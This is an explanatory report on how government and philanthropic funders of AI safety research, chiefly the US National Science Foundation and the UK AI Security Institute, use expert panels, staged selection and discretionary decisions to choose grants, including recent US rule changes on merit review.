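# Expert panel review at government and foundation funders of AI safety research

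## What panel review is and which AI safety funders use it

Panel review is a way of choosing which research to fund. Several experts assess the proposals, and a group of those experts discusses, scores or ranks the proposals. Public science agencies have used panel review for decades, and some funders of AI safety research use it too. Others use discretionary grantmaking, in which one person or a small staff team decides without a binding vote or ranking by outside experts.

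AI safety research looks for ways to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Much of it is alignment research. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, describes alignment research in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* as work on how to build and deploy AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human oversight. Other projects study AI in the settings where people use it. The institute has funded studies of AI in medicine, courts and telecom networks (*20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*).

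### A proposal's path through a panel

Suppose a university team wants two years of funding to find out whether a language model can hide its abilities from its testers. The team starts with the funder's call for proposals, which explains what subjects the funder cares about, who may apply, how much money is available and how it will judge proposals. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research in nearly every science, gives applicants at least 90 days to respond. Some funders first ask for an expression of interest, a short application they use to decide who may submit a full proposal. Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, does this for technical research. The Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million that the UK AI Security Institute runs with other governments, companies and foundations, did the same.

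When the proposal arrives, staff check that it is complete and that the team is eligible. NSF can return a proposal that breaks the rules without review. In December 2025, *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025) also allowed the agency to return proposals with too little content to review effectively. Unlike checking a page limit, this takes some scientific judgement, and a staff member makes the decision before any outside expert sees the proposal.

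The programme officer is the funder's employee who picks reviewers, runs the review and recommends or decides awards. For the team's proposal, the officer might want one reviewer who tests language models for a living and another who knows the statistics of such tests. An external reviewer is an expert outside the funder's staff who assesses a proposal in writing. Some external reviewers only send in their assessment (NSF calls them ad hoc reviewers), while others also sit on the panel. The officer has to watch for conflicts of interest, which are ties between reviewer and applicant, through employment, co-authorship, funding or rivalry, that could sway the assessment.

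Panel meetings differ from funder to funder. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, describes its own panels in unusual detail in *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026). At least three panel members write critiques of each application and give it preliminary scores from 1 (the best) to 9. The panel then generally discusses only the applications whose average score is in the top half. After the discussion, every member scores the application, and the average becomes its final score. On a panel of twenty, seventeen of those scores may therefore come from members who know the application mainly from the discussion.

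Reviewers also discuss proposals less than they used to. NIH announced in *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) that most panels in its next round would discuss only 30 to 35 per cent of applications, because it had more than 35,000 to review. Applications in the middle third can still be funded without discussion. NSF (2025) told its staff in a memo that programme officers would be able to recommend an award without panel discussion if the individual reviews support it well enough. So when a funder reports that experts reviewed a proposal, they may have scored it separately without discussing it.

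The simplest way to turn scores into awards is to rank the proposals and fund them from the top until the budget runs out. The cutoff is called the funding line. Large agencies tend not to follow the ranking that strictly. NIH has told its institutes to weigh the reviews against their priorities and budgets instead of relying on a funding line. NSF's *How We Make Funding Decisions* lists other factors the agency may consider alongside the reviews, including whether a project would build capacity in a new research area. NSF can therefore reject a proposal that got top marks from every reviewer and fund one that scored lower. The programme officer makes a recommendation, and the division director, one level up, generally gives the final approval.

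Finally, NSF sends the team the reviews, with the reviewers' identities removed, and a summary of the panel's view if a panel met. A rejected team may ask NSF to reconsider, or may substantially revise the proposal and resubmit it. The team may have little of the panel's reasoning to work from, because NSF now wants most panel summaries to be no longer than five sentences.

### Advice, decision and criteria

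The word "panel" doesn't distinguish between who gives advice, who makes the decision, and who writes the criteria, though a funder can arrange each separately.

The separation between expert advice and funding decisions is clearest in the UK AI Security Institute's systemic safety grants, which funded the studies of courts and telecom networks. External reviewers cut the applications down to a shortlist, which a panel of outside experts with an outside chair then assessed. Both groups' role was formally advisory, and the institute made the final selection.

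Advisory panels have considerable power if everyone follows their advice, and American science policy has been arguing about that power. In August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on federal grants. *Trump Gives Political Appointees Final Say on Grants* (Zhang, 2025) reported that the order permits peer review only as advice, which agencies must not treat as "de facto binding" or routinely defer to. NSF's panels had no formal power to award grants before the order either, but its drafters seem to have believed that staff usually followed the panels, and they wanted political appointees to have the final say. NSF's December 2025 memo, in a passage on conference grants, cites the order as the reason for requiring final sign-off by the agency's Chief Science Officer. The White House budget office later proposed wider rules that would give appointees approval power over grants,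 and NSF planned to align with them. By November 2026 NSF had backed away from that plan, according to *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* (van Deelen, 2026), which relayed a report in *Inside Higher Ed*. Both sides left room for panels, and the dispute was over how much influence they should have.

The criteria for judging proposals get less attention than who reviews them, but may matter as much. The National Science Board, which oversees NSF, approves the two criteria that all NSF reviewers apply: intellectual merit (would the project advance knowledge?) and broader impacts (would it benefit society?). Individual programmes can add more. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, published by the UK AI Security Institute, lists five criteria for expressions of interest, beginning with whether the research fits the project's objectives, and lets each co-funder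 score full applications by its own criteria. Coefficient Giving publishes a list of research areas with suggested projects and asks applicants to read it first. If an applicant's idea fits none of those areas, even an independent reviewer can do little for it. A lone grantmaker who has published narrow criteria may have less discretion than a panel with vague ones.

### Where six funders stand

The table lists funders roughly in order, from those that build outside experts into their process to those that let one person decide. Schmidt Sciences is a philanthropic organisation that backs the Alignment Project and also runs its own calls for proposals. The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises giving for a few wealthy donors. Manifund is an online platform that hosts regrantors, individuals who each hold a budget from a donor and decide alone which grants to make from it.

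| Funder | Who advises | Who decides | Who writes the criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | External reviewers, often as a panel | Division director, on the programme officer's recommendation | National Science Board, plus each programme |
| UK AI Security Institute | External reviewers and a panel | The institute and its co-funders | The institute; co-funders may use their own |
| Schmidt Sciences | Staff and outside reviewers | Schmidt Sciences | Schmidt Sciences |
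| Survival and Flourishing Fund | A small group of recommenders | The donors | Largely each recommender |
| Coefficient Giving | Staff, who may consult outsiders | Senior staff, on a grantmaker's recommendation | Staff |
| Manifund | Whomever the regrantor asks | The regrantor, after basic checks by Manifund | The regrantor |

At all six funders, somebody can overrule the experts, so no panel's vote is binding. The funders differ in how much expert opinion that person has to read first. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is the hardest to classify. Its recommenders judge as individuals, which resembles discretionary grantmaking, but several of them judge the same applications and donors use their combined numbers as a guide, which closely resembles a panel. The British row describes the Alignment Project, which has closed to applications. The institute wrote on the project's home page, *The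 Alignment Project*, that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

### Why a funder might want a panel, and why it might not

Supporters and critics of panel review both make confident claims that are so far unproven. It helps to ask what would have to be true for each claim to hold.

The most common argument for a panel is breadth of knowledge. The Alignment Project's first 60 grants covered topics in mathematics, economics and cognitive science, and hardly any programme officer could judge all of that alone. The National Science Board (2026) called a competitive process that relies on expert review "the best method for awarding funds". But the Board oversees the system it was assessing, and in the same list of strengths it wanted NSF's programme directors to have power over decisions, so it can't have meant a binding panel. Breadth is a reason to seek expert advice, and a lone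 grantmaker who phones five specialists before deciding also gets a fair amount of it.

Jesus Soriano, an NSF programme officer and president of the union at the agency, said at a press conference covered by Zhang that merit review ensures a judgement on the merits "without conflict of interest". Rules can keep an applicant's colleagues and co-authors off the panel, but they don't address shared opinion. If most people qualified to judge AI safety proposals belong to the same two or three schools of thought, a panel could satisfy every conflict rule and still be biased.

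A public agency also wants a panel because it has to answer to legislators and rejected applicants, and it can show them the expert reviews. A donor spending private money has fewer people to answer to. Another reason to use a panel is the volume of applications. Carrie Wolinetz, a former senior adviser to NIH's director, told Zhang that no single individual could be meaningfully involved in decisions on NIH's 60,000 applications; she expected either a huge bottleneck or a box-ticking exercise. She was talking about political appointees, but the same would apply to anyone deciding alone on that many applications. Most AI safety funders receive far fewer. The Alignment Project's first round drew a little over 800.

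A common complaint about panels is that they are slow. NSF tries to answer applicants within six months. In its 2025 memo, it conceded that finding three reviewers can take too long for some proposals, and it lowered the usual minimum to two, one of whom may be a staff member. McKenzie (2026) reported in *FYI science policy briefs* that some critics think the agency will pick worse projects as a result. Whether they are right depends on how much the third reviewer contributed, which researchers could measure. Panels may not have to be slow, either. The Alignment Project's published timetable allowed eight to ten weeks between the first deadline and the final decision, including a panel and four weeks of redrafting.

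Ian Banks, science policy director at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Zhang that review committees are "notoriously conservative" and give lower scores to novel or risky proposals. NSF's leadership has some sympathy with this view. In *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*, Stone (2026), writing as the agency's acting head, called merit review the gold standard but also announced experiments with "Golden Tickets", which let a single reviewer champion an exceptional proposal that might not survive panel consensus. Averaging scores could contribute to this conservatism. On NIH's scale, where 1 is best, scores of 1, 1 and 7 have the same mean as three scores of 3, so a proposal that two reviewers loved ties with one that all three merely liked. If panels do lean this way, a field with few settled methods probably suffers from it more than most.

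Banks also made the bolder claim that one person who has developed a taste for worthwhile research can do much better than a panel, usually at far lower cost. The claim about cost is plausible, since the UK AI Security Institute's systemic safety programme used more than 150 external reviewers to help choose 20 projects. But some of the large numbers in this debate measure applicants' time rather than reviewers'. R&D World's *NSF mandates immediate open access, disallows grant funds to pay for it* reports an NSF estimate of 120 hours of applicants' time per proposal, which over more than 43,000 proposals a year comes to 5.16 million hours, or roughly 620 hours per award. A lone grantmaker who required the same paperwork would take up just as much of applicants' time, while a panel that accepted three-page proposals would save most of it. Testing whether one person chooses better would require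 tracking how the projects picked by each method turned out, and Banks gave Zhang no such figures.

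## Advisory panels at the US National Science Foundation

The Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme is the clearest case of NSF using outside experts to help choose AI safety projects. A learning-enabled system is any system that includes machine learning, such as a self-driving car or software that helps doctors choose treatments. The programme ran for two rounds, with deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024, and NSF has since archived it. NSF planned to spend $20 million on about 18 projects, with two private donors helping to pay.

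### What the call ruled out

NSF's 2023 call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, excluded four kinds of project. NSF would not fund projects that applied existing machine learning methods without addressing safety characteristics such as robustness or rare extreme events, projects on learning-enabled systems that ignored their safety, or projects that made a system safer mainly by making it better at its ordinary task. It also excluded research on securing systems against people who deliberately try to make them misbehave.

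Excluding ordinary performance gains makes sense, since almost anyone who builds a more accurate system can claim to have built a safer one. Excluding adversaries had larger consequences, because many language model safety researchers study how users get chatbots to break their rules, and they could not enter that work in the competition. NSF gave no reason in the call. It may have wanted to avoid overlap, since Michael Littman, then an NSF division director, told Federal News Network that the agency had set up other programmes for problems in AI and computer security.

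The exclusion didn't cover all work described as "adversarial". In the first round, NSF funded a University of Virginia project that generates adversarial driving scenarios to find faults in autonomous vehicle software. These scenarios are rare but realistic hazards, not deliberate attacks on the car.

NSF also required every team to state in plain English what safety meant for its system as a whole, in a form it could either define mathematically or measure. The team had to name the conditions under which the system would be safe, offer a technique for establishing how safe it was, and check that technique in simulations, prototypes or real systems. These requirements suit an engineer who wants to prove that a drone will stay out of a forbidden area much better than they suit the team from the earlier example, which wanted to find out whether a language model can hide its abilities from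 testers. That team could have pointed to NSF's interest in reverse-engineering learned models to find behaviour that ordinary testing misses, and to its mention of systems "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is close to the central worry of alignment research. But it would still have needed a precise safety property for a whole system while it was still trying to establish whether the problem exists.

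NSF settled much about which kind of safety research would win before reviewers read any proposals. Only American universities and non-profit research organisations could apply, so the safety teams at AI companies could not compete in their own name. Each researcher could join only one proposal per deadline and hold at most two awards over the life of the programme.

### From submission to decision

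Applicants submitted a full proposal to NSF, with up to 15 pages describing the project, without first sending an expression of interest. They could propose a Foundation project costing up to $800,000 over three years or a Synergy project costing up to $1.5 million over four. Synergy projects had to include experiments on an actual learning-enabled system. NSF expected to make up to five Foundation and four Synergy awards at each deadline. At the maximum sizes, these would total the $10 million a year it had planned.

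Four programme officers from three of NSF's computing divisions managed the competition. They would return a proposal without review if it lacked a required section. Each team had to list everyone involved, including unpaid consultants, so that staff could exclude those people's close contacts from reviewing the proposal. Applicants could suggest reviewers or name people they did not want, but the programme officer could ignore both lists.

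A programme officer and, usually, three to ten people from outside NSF then read each proposal. In the call, NSF reserved the right to use written reviews alone, without a panel meeting.

All reviewers applied NSF's two standing criteria, intellectual merit and broader impacts. Under each, they had to consider how much the project could achieve, how original it was, whether the plan was sound, whether the team was qualified, and whether it had the resources. For this programme, NSF added four criteria, one for each required section of the proposal.

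- **Components.** Which parts of the robot learn from data, and why are they appropriate for it? The team might explain why the robot needs a learned vision system when a fixed map would be simpler.
- **Rationale.** What does safety mean here, in plain language but precisely, and why does it matter? The team might promise that the robot will touch a patient less than once in a million trips.
- **Safety plan.** Under what conditions does the promise hold, and how will the team establish that it does? Here the team would state its assumptions about lighting, floors and how people move, and describe its method of analysis.
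- **Validation.** How will the team check its method in practice? A Synergy project would have to finish with a real robot.

All four criteria test whether a team can make a rigorous safety argument, but none covers how much harm the research would prevent if it succeeded, which is usually an AI safety funder's main reason for backing a project. Reviewers who cared about that had to consider it under broader impacts, a criterion that NSF's own staff find less clear than intellectual merit and that most of them give less weight. In a National Science Board (2025) survey of staff, 96 per cent thought it clear how to assess intellectual merit, against 53 per cent for broader impacts. Although NSF's rules call for full consideration of both, 61 per cent gave intellectual merit more weight and only 5 per cent gave more to broader impacts. The survey drew a little over 200 answers to each question,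 covered the whole agency and left out external reviewers, so it can't show how the safety panels behaved.

Each reviewer generally wrote an assessment and gave the proposal a summary rating. The programme officer then made a recommendation to the division director, as was usual at NSF. Even after the director approved a proposal, only an officer in NSF's grants office could commit the agency to funding it. A university that started hiring after an encouraging call from its programme officer did so at its own risk.

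Littman, who ran one of the three divisions involved, said that NSF wanted to apply to software the safety principles learned from building bridges and aeroplanes, and that it had received "some really fantastic proposals". He didn't say how many, and NSF does not appear to have published the number of applications for either round, so it is impossible to say how selective the panels were. NSF funds roughly one proposal in five across all its programmes, according to R&D World's figures.

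### Donors who could watch but not choose

The two private donors were Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, and Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme, a quarter of the planned total, and classed the grant under potential risks from advanced AI.

NSF ran the review and made the awards. The donors could observe the review and read the proposals, the panel summaries and the reviews with the reviewers' names removed. The donors' employees could not take part in any proposal, even unpaid or by writing a letter of support. Grantees had to credit the donors in their publications, and NSF agreed to give the donors information from the projects' annual and final reports.

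So the donors neither advised on proposals nor chose between them. They probably had some say in the programme's purpose, because NSF said its objective was to build on the joint goals of all three organisations. If so, they had influence at the stage that mattered most, when the scope of the competition was set, and lost fairly little by giving up a vote on individual projects.

Giving money through NSF was unusual for Open Philanthropy, whose own staff normally pick its grants. It gained access to NSF's reviewers and to university departments that might never have applied to a private AI safety funder. In return, it accepted that NSF might fund projects Open Philanthropy's staff would have turned down. Reviewers may also have spoken more carefully in live meetings because a major funder of their field was listening, and removing names from written reviews would not prevent that. No evidence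 has emerged on whether they did.

### What the reviewers picked

In the first round, NSF gave $10.9 million to 11 projects, two more than planned, at an average of just under $1 million each. Most concern machines that act in the physical world, or methods for controlling them. A Princeton team is building a system that monitors self-driving cars and home robots and intervenes when needed. Researchers at Virginia Tech and Berkeley are working on power systems during rare events. Only two projects are plainly about generative AI: one at Harvard on mathematical assurances for systems like ChatGPT, and one at UCLA and the University of Illinois on checking and enforcing safety constraints on the output of AI programs.

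NSF made further awards in the 2024 round. Its programme page links to a database of funded projects, but the agency doesn't seem to have announced a total for that round as it did for the first.

Investigators from both rounds met in Philadelphia in February 2025, at a workshop that Rajeev Alur of the University of Pennsylvania organised. According to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), most of them came from control theory, cyber-physical systems (computers that run physical machines) or formal methods (mathematical proofs about how software behaves). The organisers considered this too narrow a base for AI safety, so they also invited specialists in machine learning theory and language models. They assigned one of the four working groups to attacks and defences, including attacks on language models and AI agents. The investigators therefore helped write a research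 agenda that covered adversaries, a subject that NSF's rules had excluded when it chose them.

The programme may have funded so many control theorists because the call attracted them, because reviewers preferred them, or because they wrote the best proposals. NSF hasn't released the data on applicants needed to tell which. The wording of the call was probably the biggest factor, though. The workshop's report traces the programme to concerns about autonomous systems and robotics, and the sections NSF required resemble a control engineer's checklist. If few people who study language models applied, no panel could have funded many of them.

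The eleven projects may well be the best that NSF received, judged by the criteria it set. But a donor worried about language models that deceive their developers would have needed a different call for proposals, since a better panel would have been of little use.

### An appointee above the panel

Since the programme's last deadline, rule changes have increased political control over NSF's panels and reduced the number of outside reviews.

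The political control comes from Executive Order 14332, the August 2025 order that allows peer review only as advice. Each agency must name a senior appointee to review grants. According to Seger (2025), in *White House Issues Executive Order on Oversight of Federal Grants*, this can be a presidential appointee or a non-career member of the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of federal management. The appointee checks grants both when the agency announces a funding opportunity and when it makes awards, according to Government Executive (2025).

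The White House's main reasons for the order were that applying for grants had become so convoluted that only organisations with extensive legal help could win them, and that federal money went to "unfocused research of marginal social utility". Seger, writing for FASEB, a federation of biology societies, called the order the latest attempt to subvert peer review. Federal staff who handle grants told Government Executive that they feared political interference and more bureaucracy.

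The complaint about convoluted applications is partly justified. NSF would return a safety proposal that lacked a correctly labelled section, which favours universities with experienced grants offices. But requiring another official to approve each award does not shorten the form. Critics worried about political interference have mostly focused on an appointee blocking awards that a panel liked, but the appointee's power over announcements could matter more. One sentence in the safety programme's call excluded all research on adversaries, and no reviewer had a chance to object. An appointee who added or removed a sentence like that would shape the results more than one who vetoed a few projects, and outsiders would find it much harder to notice.

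Under the wider rules that the White House budget office proposed in May 2026, appointees would also review whether projects advance the president's policy priorities. *New Trump Administration Rules on Federal Science Funding*, published by Homeland Security News Wire, reported nearly 500,000 public comments by the July deadline. The article, written by a scientist who has served on federal review panels for many years, warned that the changes could displace objective assessment and would make the grant system less stable for researchers. NSF had meanwhile drafted a new policy guide that anticipated the proposal. The agency later retreated from the May proposal, as van Deelen reported, but this did not undo the 2025 order.

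### Fewer reviews and less discussion

NSF itself made the changes below the level of the appointee. In a staff memo, *Updates to Merit Review Processes* (2025), it explained that a 43-day government shutdown had cancelled review panels and left a large backlog, but that it still had to commit as much of its yearly budget as possible by the end of September 2026. NSF was also short of staff. According to Cobb's *NSB Receives Update on NSF Restructuring and Changes to Merit Review* (2026), by February 2026 it had 65 per cent of the staff it had employed a year earlier, mostly because of voluntary resignations.

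NSF took the ideas for the changes from a survey of its staff, so the changes were not simply a political imposition. The main changes took effect in December 2025.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews per full proposal | At least three, or fewer with a written justification | At least two, with no justification needed |
| Reviews by NSF staff | Did not normally count towards the minimum | One may replace an external review |
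| Proposals with low scores | Officer could decline them without discussion, but panellists could ask to discuss them | Panellists can no longer ask |
| Proposals with high scores | Went to the panel where one met | Officer may recommend an award without discussion |
| Panel summary | Often commented on each criterion | Usually five sentences at most |

NSF has described its rule on staff reviews in three documents that don't quite agree. In the memo, it reserves staff reviews for "rare circumstances" in which the officer has tried and failed to get two external ones. In the public notice that followed, NSF wrote that one of the two reviews may be internal but left out that condition. The loosest wording is in the sentence NSF then added to its policy guide, which applicants see. It requires at least two reviewers and adds that staff can conduct the reviews, which could be read as allowing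 both to be internal. NSF probably didn't intend that, since it promised in the memo not to replace or remove external review.

The programme officer in charge of a proposal may write the internal review if the subject is within their expertise and they have no conflict of interest. The same officer could also choose the single external reviewer, decide that no panel needs to discuss the proposal, and recommend the award. The division director would still have to agree, but this is close to discretionary grantmaking with one outside opinion. NSF argues that its officers generally have the technical knowledge to make recommendations without three or more reviews. That is plausible in a settled discipline, but less so for a proposal that combines, say, mathematics with the behaviour of language models.

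Panellists have lost the right to ask for a discussion. This change has had less attention, but it took away one of their few formal powers over the programme officer. If two reviewers score an odd but promising safety proposal low, a panellist who thinks it has merit can no longer insist that the group discuss it.

Opinion inside NSF seems mixed. Briefly's *NSF softens grant-review rules to cope with backlog* excerpts a *Nature* report in which one programme officer welcomed "a little more flexibility", especially for proposals that fail to meet basic criteria, but also had reservations. The grants office at Monmouth University warned its researchers that with fewer reviewers, there would be fewer varied viewpoints to balance one another, and more emphasis on fit with the programme than on speculative potential. It also expected an internal reviewer to pull decisions towards NSF's own priorities.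 The office made these predictions when the rules were new, and NSF has published nothing that would test them.

Each part of NSF has discretion over how it reviews proposals. FASEB reported that one directorate still requires two external reviews and holds panel discussions for proposals with variable scores. That seems a sensible way to limit meetings, because discussion is most useful where reviewers disagree.

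### The Board's competing advice

Days after the new rules took effect, the National Science Board published the results of a three-year study of how NSF selects research. The Board proposed keeping both standing criteria, defining them better and renaming broader impacts "societal benefits". It also proposed clarifying the role of guidance that applies to a single call, which is where the four safety criteria came from. According to the Board's *NSF Merit Review for a Changing Landscape* (2026), NSF started with one criterion in 1951, had eleven by 1974, cut them to four in 1981 and settled on the present two in the 1990s.

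Its other recommendations were to emphasise scientific progress and benefits to society together, to bring in reviewers from more industries, institutions and regions, to align NSF's awards as a whole with its strategy, and to make the process more transparent. Some of these are hard to reconcile with the December rules. COSSA, an association of social science organisations, cited the shorter panel summaries as an example in *National Science Board Releases Anticipated Merit Review Report*. A programme officer who needs only two reviews also has less reason to look for an unfamiliar expert in industry.

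Like the new rules, the Board would give NSF's staff more power, and it would extend that power to the mix of projects. The Board and the White House disagree over whether a scientist on NSF's staff or a political appointee should decide when the reviews leave room for judgement. The Board may not be in a strong position to press the point. *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* (Widder, 2026), a commentary by a long-time advocate for the agency, argues that NSF's standing within the executive branch has collapsed, though the congressional committees that set its budget have kept defending it.

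### NSF and AI safety in late 2026

NSF does not appear to have its own open call aimed at AI safety. Its page for *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* marks the programme as archived and lists no successor. A similar replacement looks unlikely, because Stone announced in September 2026 that NSF was consolidating its funding opportunities into broader ones. A team with a safety project can still apply to a general programme, but its proposal must compete with other computer science work, and the reviewers have no safety criteria to apply. That could help some projects, such as the language model study that fitted the old call badly.

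In August 2026, NSF announced 12 new funding opportunities worth over $1.5 billion. ExecutiveGov's *NSF Unveils $1.5B in Science & Engineering Funding* describes AI's role in them mainly as a tool for research in other subjects. The opportunities may still matter for panel review, because NSF plans to vary its review methods in several of them and assess whether the quality and ambition of the research change.

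The nearest thing to a successor is AI Forge, which NSF runs with DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, in collaboration with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that works on AI testing. It covers research on making AI systems understandable to people, keeping them under control, and making them withstand deliberate attack. NSF had excluded the last of these in 2023. The purpose has also changed, with AI companies and officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies helping to choose the programme's 15 research challenges, which the organisers plan to review every six months. Projects may get from about $750,000 to $3 million or more, for up to a year, according to EverGlade's *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Initiative*. Some safety researchers have welcomed the programme, and *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on the forum LessWrong,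 called it a crucial step towards getting alignment research into government and military systems.

Selection at AI Forge looks different from NSF's usual process. Universities first join a forum. Riverside Research, which administers the forum, sends members a call and passes their submissions to a Governing Council, which picks the ones that go forward to a Pitch Day. GovSignals, which hosts the programme's website, mentions no external reviewers or programme officer in the steps it lists up to that point. By August 2026, 129 institutions had joined and the first cycle had closed, but the site showed no active projects and no date for the next cycle.

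## Staged selection at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute has offered grants to outside researchers through three schemes: the Systemic Safety Grants, the Challenge Fund and the Alignment Project. All three select applications in stages, but who reviews them at each stage differs between schemes. External reviewers made the first cut for the Systemic Safety Grants, while the institute's own researchers did so for the Alignment Project. About seven in eight Alignment Project applicants were rejected before the final panel met.

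### Outside experts first: the Systemic Safety Grants

The Systemic Safety Grants pay for research on what can go wrong when hospitals, banks, courts and other institutions come to rely on AI. The British government announced the funding at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. It planned to spend £4 million of the scheme's £8.5 million on about 20 projects in a first phase, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*.

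The AI Security Institute had never delivered a grant scheme before. Its *Strengthening AI Resilience* reports that the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and Innovate UK, both part of the national funding agency UK Research and Innovation, led the review. Relying on an established agency was probably the quickest way for a new institute to find more than 150 external reviewers.

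Those reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82. The institute hasn't said how many reviews each application got, but if it was three, each reviewer would have read about six applications. An expert panel then assessed the 82 for merit and potential impact. Siân John, chief technology officer of the security company NCC Group, chaired the panel. She came from outside the institute but had a tie to the bodies running the review, because the institute also describes her as a member of EPSRC.

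The institute picked 20 of the 82. It does not appear to have published the panel's scores, so outsiders can't tell whether the panel or the institute made this second cut. The published figures would be the same if the panel had named its top 20 and the institute had agreed, or if the panel had called, say, 60 proposals fundable and let the institute choose freely among them.

A funder can reasonably keep the final decision so that someone considers the proposals as a set. A panel that scores them one at a time can't easily notice that its five favourites all study the same thing. The institute presented its 20 projects as a portfolio, with subjects ranging from risk training for union workers to the privacy of people near someone wearing an AI device. It must have accepted some overlap, because at least three of the 20 study how AI agents compete or cooperate.

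### Rolling applications: the Challenge Fund

In March 2025 the institute opened the Challenge Fund, which offered £50,000 to £200,000 for research on AI security, including cyber-attacks and the misuse of AI. According to the AI Security Institute's *AISI Challenge Fund*, only researchers at universities and non-profit organisations, in Britain or abroad, could apply.

Applicants began with an expression of interest, and the AI Security Institute's *Grants* stated that they would get an answer within two to four weeks. Those who passed this stage spent about two weeks improving the full application with a research sponsor, a researcher on the institute's staff. They could expect a decision within four weeks of submitting it. These stages add up to eight to ten weeks.

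The review timeline for each application started on the day it was submitted. This suits applicants, who don't have to wait for a deadline, but it makes the reviewers' job harder because they can't compare all the proposals at once. They have to guess what will arrive later, and if they set the standard too low in spring, there may be no money left for a better project in summer.

The institute mentions neither external reviewers nor a panel in its outline of the process. Unless the outline omits them, the Challenge Fund was closer to discretionary grantmaking than the other two schemes were.

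The UK government set one unusual priority for the fund, promising to favour innovations that would not happen without its support. In principle every funder should want this, because paying for research that someone else would have funded anyway achieves little. But it is difficult to check, since applicants know much more than the funder about their other sources of money and have an incentive to understate them. The Alignment Project's five criteria do not include this priority, although its applicants had to explain in their budgets why they needed the money.

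The institute does not appear to have published how many people applied to the Challenge Fund or how many won, so the fund can't be included in any comparison of success rates. The government said at the launch that it would announce successful projects within 12 weeks. Contracts Finder (2025), a government website for public contracts, gives a closing date of 1 August 2025, about 21 weeks after the fund opened.

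### The Alignment Project's first cut

The Alignment Project is the scheme the institute has documented best. It opened on 30 July 2025, closed its first stage on 10 September, and usually offered £50,000 to £1 million per project.

The university team in the earlier example wanted to study whether a language model can hide its abilities. Its leader needed an employment contract with the host organisation for the whole grant. A PhD student could take part but usually could not lead, and an independent researcher without an employer usually could not lead either. The host organisation also had to pass checks on its registration and finances, and to manage its cash carefully because the institute normally paid monthly in arrears.

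The team had 500 words for its problem statement. The UK AI Security Institute suggested using them to explain the problem, why it mattered, how the team would solve it and what was new about the work. The team had another 500 words for deliverables and a timeline, and 200 for the budget. It also listed its five most relevant research outputs and linked to its leader's career history. The review was not anonymous, and could hardly have been, because one criterion concerns the team.

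That criterion is capacity, which covers whether the people have the expertise and track record and whether the budget is reasonable. The others are relevance, feasibility, innovation and actionability. Relevance might have been the hardest for this team. The Alignment Project wanted ways to reduce the risks from misaligned AI, and a study that only finds out whether a model hides its abilities doesn't reduce those risks. The team would have had to explain how its results could help someone build a safeguard. Feasibility required a realistic method and schedule. Innovation required work that went beyond small improvements on what others had done, and actionability required tangible outputs and a plan for getting them to people who could use them.

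An application had to pass all five criteria, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). Unlike averaging, this rule doesn't let a brilliant idea make up for a vague plan, or a flawless plan make up for a dull idea.

Such a rule can reject many applications even when each criterion is fairly easy to meet. If the five criteria were independent and an application had a 66 per cent chance of meeting each one, its chance of meeting all five would be about 12.5 per cent (0.66⁵), almost exactly the share that got through. In reality the criteria overlap, because a strong team tends to write a feasible plan, so each one must have been somewhat harder to meet than this to produce the same result. The institute may also have limited the shortlist to the number of applicants its staff could coach. It has not published pass marks or the number of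 applications that failed each criterion.

The rule probably does the most harm to proposals that are unlikely to work but would matter enormously if they did, because a low mark for feasibility is enough to reject them, however high their other marks. A rule like this can make selection too cautious before any panel meets, although funders who worry about caution usually blame the panel.

Staff checked the expressions of interest for eligibility, then passed them to the research sponsors, who applied the rule in judging their quality. The timetable was tight. The institute planned to give applicants their results on 17 September, one week after the deadline, and later changed the date to 18 September in its answers to applicants' questions. It received over 800 applications of up to 1,200 words each. At half an hour per application, reading them all once would take about 400 hours, or a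 full working week for ten people. Sponsors could have started on early arrivals in August. Half an hour may be enough to reject a proposal that is clearly off the subject, but it is not long for deciding whether an idea in, say, complexity theory is original. The institute hasn't said how many sponsors it had, how many of them read each application, or whether it kept to the date.

The institute's choice of subjects makes its use of staff for the first cut easier to justify. In *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, an introduction to its research agenda on the forum LessWrong, the institute wrote that it had deliberately focused on areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. If it was right, external reviewers from that community would have marked those areas down. Qualified outsiders are also scarce, and the institute needed its answer in a week. But if the institute was wrong about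 which areas deserve more attention, nobody in the first stage was likely to object.

### Coaching, and a ban on the coaches

The institute shortlisted 101 applicants and assigned each a research sponsor by subject. Applicants had until 15 October, four weeks after the planned date for first-stage results, to expand their 500 words into a full proposal with a project plan and detailed costs.

Sponsors could help with nearly every part of an application, including narrowing the question, criticising the method, pointing out risks and matching the budget to the work. They also made a final check that the application met the project's standards before the applicant submitted it. This support may have helped an economist or mathematician who had never written about AI alignment more than any eligibility rule. The institute said it wanted people from fields new to the topic, and such people often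 don't know what an alignment funder expects to read.

The institute barred sponsors from the final assessment panel to avoid what it called "advocacy bias". Someone who has spent a month improving a proposal will find it hard to judge it impartially, and may want the applicant to succeed out of professional pride. The institute also did not allow sponsors to tell applicants the result.

The ban has a drawback, because the sponsor knows the proposal best. After four weeks of conversation, the sponsor can often tell whether a team understands its own method, which a panel can't learn from the polished document. The panel may also credit the applicant with ideas that came from the sponsor. A funder could give the panel some of the sponsor's knowledge by letting the sponsor answer factual questions without voting. The institute hasn't said whether it allowed this.

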